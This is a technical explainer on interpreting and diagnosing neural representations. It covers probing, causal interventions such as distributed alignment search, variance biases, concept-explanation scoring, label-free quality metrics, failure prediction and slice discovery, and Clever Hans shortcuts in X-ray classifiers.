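| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the start and end of a phrase with accuracy far above the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction at all. Erasing the part of speech hurt prediction badly, much more than random removal did. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

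The drop to 7.1% for grammatical relations is less convincing than it looks, because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. The method also erases whatever correlates with the property. Suppose text and shape agree on 80% of the signs. After the text direction is removed, the remaining vector (*s*, *s*) still predicts text 80% of the time, so the method removes shape as well. The model's output is then always zero, which makes text seem essential even though the model ignores it.

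As a second control, Elazar and colleagues give the model the correct value of the erased property and retrain the final step. If performance recovers, losing that property can account for the damage. In the example of the signs, restoring the text would allow a correct guess of the shape only 80% of the time, which would show that the erasure had also removed something else. In BERT, word prediction recovered fully when the erased property was coarse part of speech, but only to 73.8% when it was grammatical relations.

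The findings also apply to only one layer and one task. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends. Random removal lowered accuracy by less than half a point. BERT thus seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a hidden word.

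### Effects that the intervention creates

Researchers can train a direction, rather than start with a probe, so that copying the activation along it from one input to another changes the output in the desired way. The best-known method is distributed alignment search. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this method can find a direction that works only because of the intervention, even though it optimises the effect itself and so seems to avoid directions that the model ignores.

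Their toy network turns a number *x* into three hidden activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes the output 2*h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub> = *x*. The output does not depend on *h*<sub>1</sub>, and *h*<sub>2</sub> could affect it but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only *h*<sub>3</sub> normally carries the signal to the output. Suppose we copy the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The intervention produces the output for *x* = 5 without changing *h*<sub>3</sub>. The difference in *h*<sub>1</sub> between the two runs determined how far the activations moved along the direction, and this movement made *h*<sub>2</sub> nonzero.

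Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of some milk and stops before the recipient's name. The correct answer is "Mary", and the model needs to keep track of which name came first. The researchers trained one direction to carry this information in the hidden neurons of one layer, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. For each direction, they copied in the value from a sentence with the names in the other order, then measured what percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's scores disappeared. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

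| What they copied | Hidden neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes every test. For the direction in the hidden neurons, most of the effect depends on a component that cannot affect the output by itself, and copying the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Many such directions are possible because the layer's 3,072 hidden neurons feed into only 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions disconnected from the output. Researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

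Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that a representation normally varies partly along directions that don't affect later steps, and that a correct explanation can include such variation. To show this, they applied the test from the second row of the table to *h*<sub>3</sub> in the toy network, the activation that everybody agrees carries the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying only that part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so *h*<sub>3</sub> keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test.

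This calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for copying a direction requires, gives an output of 5, so *h*<sub>3</sub> passes, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than *h*<sub>3</sub> does. Either way, the test cannot identify the right direction in this network, which supports the reply's main point. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden activations swaps the roles of the two directions.

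The dispute over GPT-2 is partly about the size of the effect. The direction in the hidden neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that removes nearly half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. They also found similar directions for facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably fail on any other.

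The −8% is the strongest evidence for debugging. It does not depend on splitting a direction into parts, and it means that the layer as a whole passes on almost nothing about name order that helps produce the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that when a representation is split into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying each one separately add up to approximately the effect of copying everything. The sum is exact in the toy network. Copying (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, copying (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and copying *h*<sub>3</sub> raises it by 4, for a total of 4. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole representation only if the rest of the representation pushes the output back.

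A method that rewards large effects will favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at 18,221 places in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, the learned direction changed the output significantly more than copying everything did. At the last step before the output, directions trained in the usual way typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of swapping the entire input. When they changed only the training objective, so that directions were trained to match that effect, the directions came within 3% of it in the median case. Most of the excess therefore comes from the training objective, and a larger effect does not mean that a direction isolates the property better.

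Copying the whole representation at one place can understate that place's role if the model also stores the same information elsewhere. To allow for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also copied each place together with another part of the sentence and measured what the place added. The learned direction still had a larger effect than copying the whole representation at 15,998 places. An engineer who reports the effect of a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of copying the whole representation at the same place, which requires no training.

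Nobody knows how often dormant pathways affect real studies, because ordinary networks come with no independent record of their normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such a record by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but unusual activations could switch them on. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen then trained directions on the altered models. When the planted pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, 81–100% of the successful interventions owed most of their effect to those pathways. Directions used pathways hidden in unusual combinations of normal activity much less often.

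Checking how far an intervention moves the activations did not expose these cases. On the same task, successes that depended on a planted pathway were typically closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results with a test that forces later neurons back into their normal range and measures how much of the effect disappears. In unmodified models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions. This suggests that few of those successes depended on pathways that show up in individual neurons, because the test caught 80–94% of such pathways when they were planted. But it caught at most 2.6% of planted pathways hidden in combinations of neurons, so it could easily have missed pathways of that kind in the unmodified models.

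### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Before intervening, an engineer has to choose a direction. Variance can be a very poor guide to which directions matter, although many analyses start with those along which activations vary most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about the same string of binary digits. One answer was a simple linear function of the digits and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, and its final step computed both as linear classifications of the same representation. Yet the linear answer explained over 50% of the variance in that representation and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

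A principal component analysis of this network would mislead an engineer, because the leading components showed clear clusters for the easy answer and almost no sign of the hard one. Looking at single neurons would not have helped much either, since most neurons that carried information about the hard answer responded more to the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons for the imbalance. The first is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the representation. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed. The second is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several different ways at once, which spreads the feature's variance over many directions. The researchers found similar biases in other kinds of network, and also found a bias towards features that are merely more common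 in the training data.

Comparisons between models suffer from the same bias. A standard method measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in two networks. By this measure, a network trained on both questions was almost the same as one trained on the easy question alone, and very different from one trained on the hard question alone. Networks trained only on the hard question were not very similar even to each other. So if an engineer replaces an encoder and the new representations closely resemble the old ones, the new encoder still may not compute the rarer or more difficult features that the old one did.

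Variance is an unreliable guide to what a model uses because a later step can give a weak signal a large weight. If *a* and *b* are independent and vary equally, the representation (10*a*, *b*) has 99% of its variance in the first dimension. But a downstream model that computes 0.1*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> = *a* + *b* depends equally on both. Keeping only the first principal component would retain 99% of the variance and lose half of what determines the output. Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem because they are trained to keep the reconstruction error small. Omitting a feature that explains 5% of the variance increases that error only slightly, even if the feature determines one of the network's two answers.

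It makes more sense to rank directions by how much an intervention on them changes the output than to treat them all as equally important. In the network with two questions, the final step uses only two directions, and the others don't affect its answers. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose which directions to test with the same variance-based tools, so they may confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of others. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible. An engineer who knows that the network answers two questions will notice that the leading components account for only one of them.

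In the extreme case, a system can use information that no simple probe could find. Lampinen and colleagues cite homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step depends on the data, but the intermediate values look meaningless without the key. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most practical purposes, and there is no reason to expect it in trained networks, but it shows that a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent or unused.

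### Scoring an explanation made of concepts

Many tools explain an image classifier with a list of concepts, each a direction in the representation, and a score for how important each concept is to each class. Because of the problems with deletion, Kumar and Ahuja test such explanations without altering the representation. They compute the class scores that the explanation implies and compare them with the model's own. If *p*<sub>*c*,*k*</sub>(*h*) is the strength of concept *k* for class *c* in the representation *h*, and α<sub>*c*,*k*</sub> is its stated importance, the implied score is

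$$\hat y_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,p_{c,k}(h)$$

They allow only this weighted sum because it is roughly the calculation that a reader of the explanation has to do in their head. Earlier tests added more machinery, such as a small trained network, which could make up for gaps in the explanation. One of their two error measures is the average absolute difference between the scores. For the other, they convert both sets of scores into probabilities *q*<sub>*c*</sub> and *q̂*<sub>*c*</sub> and compute

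$$\tfrac12\sum_c |q_c-\hat q_c|$$

averaged over the test images. This error is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

To check the measure, they applied it to explanations of known quality. An explanation built from the classifier's own final weights had an error of 0. Replacing the importance scores with random numbers raised the error to 0.862, and randomising the concepts as well raised it to 0.883. Two earlier measures failed this check. One did not use the importance scores, so it gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score. The other used a trained network, which matched the classifier's top choice 9% of the time for the perfect explanation but 98% of the time for a completely random one.

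Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on an image classifier for 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned dictionary of directions | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, from segmented images | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
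| ICE | Sums of non-negative parts | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Sums of non-negative parts, split into sub-concepts | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Directions of greatest variation | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have about the same error as the random explanation, and CDISCO does worse. ICE agrees with the classifier's top choice 98.9% of the time but gets most of the probabilities wrong. The correlation between its ranking of the classes and the classifier's is only 0.09, so the problem isn't just that its scores are too large or too small overall, which would leave the order intact. An engineer who wants to know why a classifier confuses two similar objects needs the scores of both classes, which agreement on the top choice doesn't measure.

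The ranking of the methods changed with the task. For predicting facial attributes, MCD had the smallest error and matched 96.6% of the model's answers, against 81.9% for the sparse autoencoder. Finding more concepts did not reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while several other methods barely improved or got worse. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that many methods do badly because they find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. The concepts for "piano" then have to explain the model's "piano" score for a photograph of a crab, even though no such photographs were used to find them.

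The measure works only for a model's final layer, where the true calculation is also a weighted sum. It also cannot distinguish properties that always occur together in the test images. If every round sign in the test images has text and every square sign is blank, an explanation that gives the score as 2*t* has zero error, even though removing the text direction would not change the output.

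## Predicting which inputs a representation will fail on

An engineer has to notice a failure before explaining it, but may have few labelled images for testing a newly downloaded encoder. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of likely failure in the vectors an encoder produces. The simplest methods score a whole encoder. Others score a single input, or find groups of similar inputs on which a downstream classifier makes many errors.

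### Collapse onto few dimensions

An encoder that gave every image the same vector would be useless, and self-supervised training usually prevents this. If all vectors were equal, the fraction in SimCLR's loss would be 1/(2*N* − 1) instead of close to 1, so the loss would stay high. A partial version of this fault is more common. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) showed that methods which push the vectors of different images apart, as SimCLR does, can still confine them to a small part of the space, which is called dimensional collapse. For example, if the first two dimensions always equal each other, the second adds no information. The paper attributes the collapse to image alterations that are strong along certain features, and to a tendency of training to settle on solutions that use few directions.

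Counting the directions in which the vectors vary at all would miss most cases, because a direction with almost no variation would count as much as any other. *RankMe* (2022) uses an effective rank instead, which gives weak directions less weight. Stack the vectors of *N* inputs as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub> and so on measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each singular value by their sum to get its share *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. Then

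$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

The negated sum is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when the shares are equal. Suppose a four-dimensional representation has singular values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.71, and RankMe is 2.03. The vectors vary in all four directions, but they spread out about as much as if they used two directions equally. Four equal singular values would give a RankMe of 4, and a single nonzero one would give 1.

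*RankMe* proposed this number to predict accuracy on downstream tasks without labels. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested it and several rivals on 260 vision models and six datasets. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the models in the same order as their accuracy, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Across all the models, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46, depending on the dataset, which is too weak for choosing an encoder.

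RankMe did much better within a single family of architectures, where its correlation was significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset and above 0.8 in eight of them. Some of this may only reflect size, since RankMe rises with the number of dimensions. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by that number, the correlation across all models was between −0.55 and 0.01. RankMe was meant for self-supervised models, but among the 32 of these, the original measure's correlation was significant on only two of the six datasets.

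These results do not quite refute the original claim, because *RankMe* measured *z*, the output of the small extra network that engineers discard after training. Arputharaj and colleagues measured *h*, the encoder's own output, because published encoders usually come without the extra network. The two outputs can behave differently, and *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) illustrates collapse in *z* but not in *h*. Most users have only *h*, so the newer results are the ones that apply to them.

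The most reliable measure in the comparison was intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to specify a vector's position among the others. The calculation takes the ratio of each vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. The estimate is 1 divided by the average logarithm of these ratios, so an average of 0.05 gives an intrinsic dimension of 20. In a space of many dimensions, the two neighbours tend to be almost equally far away, which makes the logarithms small and the estimate high. Lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, with correlations from −0.18 for scenes to −0.76 for flowers. For ResNets, a common family of image encoders, the correlation was not significant on four of the six datasets.

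A high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension could both be good signs. They are compatible because vectors can lie on a curved surface that spans many directions. For example, points spaced evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, but the angle alone is enough to locate each one.

A single rating also hides differences between tasks. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, followed sixteen training methods and found that segmentation (labelling each part of an image by what it shows) got worse late in training while classification improved. They compared measures by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of training stages that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. RankMe averaged −0.08 for segmentation, or 0.24 when computed from the vectors of small image patches. A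 new measure that also accounts for how well clusters of patch vectors are separated reached 0.57.

Examining the parts of that measure separately helps with diagnosis. Dai and colleagues attribute the decline of the method MoCo v3 to dimensional collapse, and that of DINO to clusters that became harder to separate. An engineer who looked only at effective rank would miss the second fault. Using the measure to select an earlier stage of training raised MoCo v3's segmentation score on one benchmark from 15.1 to 30.9, but the gain was below one point for nine of the sixteen methods.

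### A score for a single input

Effective rank describes thousands of vectors together, so it cannot identify a single photograph that a representation will fail on. Kalibhat and colleagues, who found the dimension that responds to stripes, used dimensions of that kind to build a score for individual inputs. The score uses no labels or downstream classifier.

They scale each vector to length 1 and still set the threshold at four standard deviations above the vector's mean. Dimension *j* is therefore highly active on input *i* if *h*<sub>*ij*</sub> > μ<sub>*i*</sub> + 4σ<sub>*i*</sub>, where μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the vector's mean and σ<sub>*i*</sub> its standard deviation. For a scaled vector of 2,048 dimensions with a mean of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.02, so the threshold is about 0.09. They count how often each dimension is highly active across the training images and keep those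 between the 50th and 95th percentiles. They argue that dimensions below this range respond to peculiarities of a few images, and those above it to general properties such as texture.

To support this choice, they trained linear classifiers on bands of different widths from the middle of the frequency range. They could drop up to 40% of the dimensions with little loss of accuracy, while dropping the same number at random did more harm. But an equal number of principal components worked about as well, so the vectors seem to contain a lot of redundancy that several methods can remove. The score uses an even narrower band, which keeps only 45% of the dimensions.

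Let *L*<sub>*i*</sub> be the set of highly active dimensions for input *i*, and *D* the set of dimensions kept. The score, called Q-Score, is

$$Q_i = \frac{1}{|L_i \cap D|}\sum_{j \in L_i \cap D}(h_{ij}-\mu_i)$$

The score is the average amount by which the highly active dimensions in *D* exceed the mean of the vector. If two of them have activations of 0.15 and 0.11 and the mean is 0.01, the score is 0.12. A third with an activation of 0.10 would lower the score to 0.11, even though the image would have one more of the features that are supposed to be a good sign. If no dimension in *D* is highly active, the score is undefined.

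Kalibhat and colleagues call Q-Score a reliable predictor of errors and report an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 78.78 on ImageNet-1K, the standard benchmark with a thousand classes. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold, with the classifier predicted to be right on every input that scores above it. Precision is the share of these predictions that come true, and recall is the share of correctly classified inputs that they cover.

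A random score would have an AUPRC about equal to the classifier's accuracy, because at any threshold its precision would be about the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right. Q-Score's AUPRC of 78.78 is for the BYOL encoder, where the classifier's accuracy is 69.14%, so Q-Score beats a random score by about 9.6 points. On an easier version of the benchmark with a hundred classes, the best AUPRC is 91.45 and the matching accuracy is 80.88%.

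| Encoder | Accuracy (AUPRC of a random score) | AUPRC of Q-Score | Difference | AUROC of Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 63.80 | 77.13 | 13.3 | 65.44 |
| Barlow Twins | 67.85 | 76.19 | 8.3 | 64.74 |
| BYOL | 69.14 | 78.78 | 9.6 | 64.32 |
| DINO | 75.52 | 76.68 | 1.2 | 63.23 |
| MoCo | 67.03 | 72.07 | 5.0 | 60.85 |
| SimSiam | 68.62 | 74.22 | 5.6 | 57.56 |
| SwAV | 69.95 | 75.21 | 5.3 | 57.06 |
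| VICReg | 73.63 | 75.28 | 1.7 | 56.96 |

The comparison assumes that the accuracies and the curves come from the same images, which may not be exactly true, because DINO's difference is oddly small for its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the safer figure because it does not depend on how many inputs the classifier gets right. It is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen correctly classified input scores higher than a randomly chosen misclassified one, so a random score gets 50 and a perfect score gets 100. The best result, 65.44, means that Q-Score puts about two in three of these pairs in the right order. This is better than chance, but an engineer who used Q-Score to decide which images to check by hand would miss many errors and check many images that were classified correctly.

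Kalibhat and colleagues again claim only an association. They exclude vision transformers, the architecture behind DINOv3 and many other current encoders, because vision transformers can have strongly negative activations that matter as much as the positive ones.

They also tried raising the score, which comes closer to a causal test. They trained each encoder for 50 more passes through the data, with and without a term that rewards raising low Q-Scores. A further term discourages dimensions from becoming active on every image, since that would raise the score without helping to distinguish images. Accuracy rose for all eight encoders. The largest gains, both for BYOL, were 5.8 points with a hundred classes and 3.7 with a thousand. The average gain with a thousand classes was 1.8 points, and DINO gained only 0.3. A penalty that only made the vectors sparser lowered accuracy for most encoders,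 so sparsity alone does not explain the result.

After this training, Q-Score predicted errors less well. For SimCLR, its AUROC fell from 65.44 to 59.81, because scores also rose for images that the classifier still got wrong. A high score is evidently not enough to make an image easy to classify. The extra training also changes the whole encoder, so the gain in accuracy does not show that the highly active dimensions caused it.

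### What the vector adds to confidence

A downstream classifier's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class, can be used to predict its errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes this as the standard baseline and notes that scores based on the representation consistently do worse when used alone. This suggests that scores like Q-Score are most useful before anyone has trained a classifier.

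An image with an unusual vector can still get a confident answer, though. Confidence is a single number computed from the whole vector, so near any given input it changes along only one direction. In a vector with 768 dimensions, small moves along the other 767 directions leave it almost unchanged.

Shin and Kim found that most measures of unusualness repeat what confidence already captures, namely how well the vector fits one class rather than another. Their method, CANARY, first removes the 512 leading principal components, which contain most of that information. It then measures the distance from the remainder to its hundredth-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. To put this distance and the confidence on one scale, it computes for each the share of correctly classified validation images that look no more typical than the new input. If *s*<sub>*m*</sub>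 is this share for confidence and *s*<sub>*r*</sub> the share for distance, the combined score is

$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

where *w* is a weight chosen on validation data. Take *w* = 0.8 and two images with *s*<sub>*m*</sub> = 0.5. If the first also has *s*<sub>*r*</sub> = 0.5, it scores −0.69. If the second has a vector that is more unusual than 99% of the correct ones, so that *s*<sub>*r*</sub> = 0.01, it scores −1.48 and comes earlier in the queue for checking.

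Shin and Kim tested the combination on five classifiers, using images that differed from the training data, for example because of artificial noise or unusual settings. It matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 cases. The improvement was often tiny, such as 0.42 and 0.08 points of AUROC for two versions of the same architecture. It was larger for classifiers whose confidence alone was a poor guide, and for natural differences between datasets rather than artificial ones.

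Engineers who have many labelled failures can train a predictor on them. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) did this for CLIP. They ran its activations through a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 directions, kept the 300 largest activations for each image, and trained a small network to predict whether CLIP would label the image correctly. The network's AUROC was 93.9 on CIFAR-10, 85.6 on CIFAR-100, and 81.4 on ImageNet-1K. A network trained on CLIP's original activations did worse.

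These figures are much higher than Q-Score's, but the task is different. The test images of Ma and colleagues include corrupted photographs and ones altered to fool CLIP, so a predictor can do well partly by recognising the alterations. The last stage of training also adjusts the autoencoder's directions to separate failures from successes, so the autoencoder is no longer a neutral description of CLIP. Leaving out that stage worsened the results more than leaving out the other stage they tested. When Shin and Kim used an ordinary sparse autoencoder instead of principal components, their results got about two points worse.

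Ma and colleagues also compared which directions were active in successes and failures. In failures, directions for class-specific features were weaker, and those for ambiguous content or visual style were stronger. This description could help an engineer form a hypothesis, but, like Q-Score, it rests on correlation.

Predictors trained on past failures may not carry over to new situations. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applied probes to the activations of a model that turns a robot's camera images and instructions into movements, and predicted how the robot would fail. On a real robot doing a familiar task, the probe's top prediction was 171% better than always naming the most common failure, but on a new task it was only 8% better. Its top three predictions remained well above the baseline on both tasks, and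 they may be enough to decide whether the robot should stop, try again or hand over to a person.

### Finding groups of failures

Scoring each input gives the engineer a long list of suspect images. A description that covers many errors at once, such as "purses without a buckle", makes it easier to plan a repair. That example comes from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to find such descriptions without asking people to label attributes by hand.

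They took the attributes from a second network, trained to give the same answer when someone alters the pixels slightly to fool it. The dimensions of such networks are easier to visualise. For each class, they selected the 20 dimensions that carried the most information about whether the classifier under test was wrong. They then trained a decision tree on these dimensions. The tree sorts images into groups by comparing one dimension with a threshold at each step. It uses at most three steps, so every group has a short description.

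The classifier got 30.85% of the purse images wrong. Its error rate was 41.79% on the purse images where dimension 1456 of the second network was below a threshold, and these images accounted for 64% of the errors on purses. These figures imply that they made up 47% of the purse images and that the error rate on the rest was 21%. Pictures that strongly activated the dimension showed buckles, while a sample of the errors below the threshold showed none.

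With roughly 1,300 images per class, a gap between 42% and 21% is too large to be chance, even though the procedure picks the best of many possible splits. The evidence that the buckle matters is weaker. The dimension belongs to the second network, so the classifier may not have anything like it, and purses without a visible buckle may also differ from the others in shape or size. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. They also searched the classifier's own training images, and its errors on new images may differ.

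Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft tried the method in hour-long sessions. Each examined the errors for two classes, using the decision tree, example images and visualisations of the dimensions. All could describe the dimensions for at least one class, and ten could do so for both. The other four had trouble with dimensions that mixed two things, such as sky and wires, or could not see how the images changed with the activation. Some participants spotted surprising attributes, including what looked like a hair detector for the class "seat belt". Participants most often proposed collecting more varied data.

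The participants were enthusiastic, but the study measured only whether people could understand the explanations and think of a response. Nobody tested whether a repair worked. Singla and colleagues also chose each participant's first class from five whose dimensions were easy to describe.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, replaced the decision tree with a single direction. For each class, they computed CLIP vectors for images the original classifier had not trained on, then trained a second, linear classifier on these vectors to separate the images the original got right from those it got wrong. The second classifier's weights give a failure direction *w*. Images at one end of this direction should be hard for the original classifier, and images at the other end easy. If the second classifier cannot predict errors on new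 images, the class has no consistent failure that a single direction can capture.

Because CLIP also encodes text, the same direction can rank captions. Let *r* be the vector of a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", and *c* that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". The difference *c* − *r*, scaled to length 1, represents the added detail, and its dot product with *w* estimates whether images with that detail tend to be hard or easy. The method chooses from captions prepared in advance, so it cannot identify a problem that none of them describes.

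One failure they found was in chest X-rays that showed no effusion (fluid around the lungs). Technicians take most X-rays from behind while the patient stands, but often take them from the front when the patient is too ill to stand. Frontal exposures made up 38% of the images in this class, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the images flagged by the failure direction. The overall error rate was 12.6%, which works out to 18% for frontal exposures and 9% for the others. The classifier may be using the view as a shortcut by treating it as a sign of illness.

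The direction flagged 28% of the class, more than twice the share that the classifier got wrong, so most of the flagged images were classified correctly. Jain and colleagues used CLIP's representation instead of the classifier's own because a network can memorise its training images, and their vectors may then differ from those of similar new images. Using CLIP makes the search easier, but the direction then describes which images are hard, not how the classifier processes them.

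"Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space" tests its method on deliberately created faults. One test made some kinds of image rare in the training data, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The method ranked the caption for the rare kind first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%. Another test gave an image generator a mixture of the caption "a photo of a cat" and the failure direction for cats. The generator produced white cats on grass, and across classes the classifier did worse on such "hard" images than on neutral ones. These images are better evidence for the direction than the original errors because they are new.

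### Naming attributes before looking for failures

Both methods find a group first and then describe it, and the description can be wrong. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) showed in *PRIME* why this is a particular risk with CLIP's vectors. In a set of face photographs labelled for 40 attributes, two photographs that shared at least five attributes still had a 34% chance of having vectors further apart than those of two photographs picked at random. A cluster of nearby vectors can therefore leave out many images that have the attribute named in its caption and include others that don't.

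One method has a tagging model list what each image shows before looking for failures. It then searches for combinations of up to four tags on which the classifier's accuracy is much lower than for the class as a whole. A combination counts only if removing any one of its tags gives a group with higher accuracy. The classifier recognised 82% of foxes but only 48% of foxes in dry grass. Its accuracy was 86% for apes but 42% for black apes hanging from a branch. On new images, accuracy was between 69% and 73% for each of those three tags alone and 41% for all three together, so no single tag explains the drop.

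Some of the groups found by this kind of search may have low accuracy only by chance, so the results need to be checked. About 100 tags per class give some four million combinations of up to four tags, although few of them match enough images to count. Rezaei and colleagues repeated the measurement on images they had not used in the search. In the dataset with the foxes and apes, accuracy on groups defined by three tags was still an average of 27 points below accuracy on the whole class. The method depends on its tagging model, which may lack the terms for medical images, and its tags can be ambiguous, as when "white" could describe either the fox or the snow.

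Later work has extended the search for failures to other systems. *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out that a fixed set of test images covers some combinations of factors poorly, which makes it hard to isolate the one behind a failure. It instead searches for failures in text-to-image models by writing new prompts. *GH-ESD* (2025) addresses systems that locate objects, which can miss one object in a picture and find all the others. A language model proposes patterns of failure, a vision-language model checks them against specific image regions, and a statistical test determines which patterns hold. *GH-ESD* also provides what seems to be the first set of such failures identified by experts, which researchers can use to check a method's findings.

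With either of these, the attributes still come from outside the model. *CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then compute their answer from those concepts alone. It looks for groups of errors in the concept values, so its descriptions use quantities that the answer depends on. General-purpose encoders such as CLIP have no such layer, so a description of one of their failure groups remains a hypothesis to test with an intervention.

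## Finding and removing shortcuts in a pretrained encoder

A description of a failure group shows where a classifier goes wrong, but to fix the problem an engineer also needs to know whether it lies in the classifier or in the encoder beneath it. Kauffmann and colleagues, whose COVID-19 classifier gave false alarms on one of its two data sources, traced several faults to pretrained encoders and tried to remove some of them. They published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

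Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to slight, unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture. The name now describes models that reach correct answers through shortcuts.

### A gap between two data sources

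Kauffmann and colleagues built their classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. They combined two X-ray collections to imitate the early pandemic, when images of COVID-19 patients were scarce. The first, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), dates from 1992 to 2015, so none of its patients had COVID-19. The second, which they call GitHub after the website that hosts it, had 342 positive and 193 negative images from many places.

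The linear classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images) was 88.6% overall. It made no mistakes on the NIH images, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%. It gave false alarms on 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%), and with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference from the 45 NIH test images, on which it gave no false alarms.

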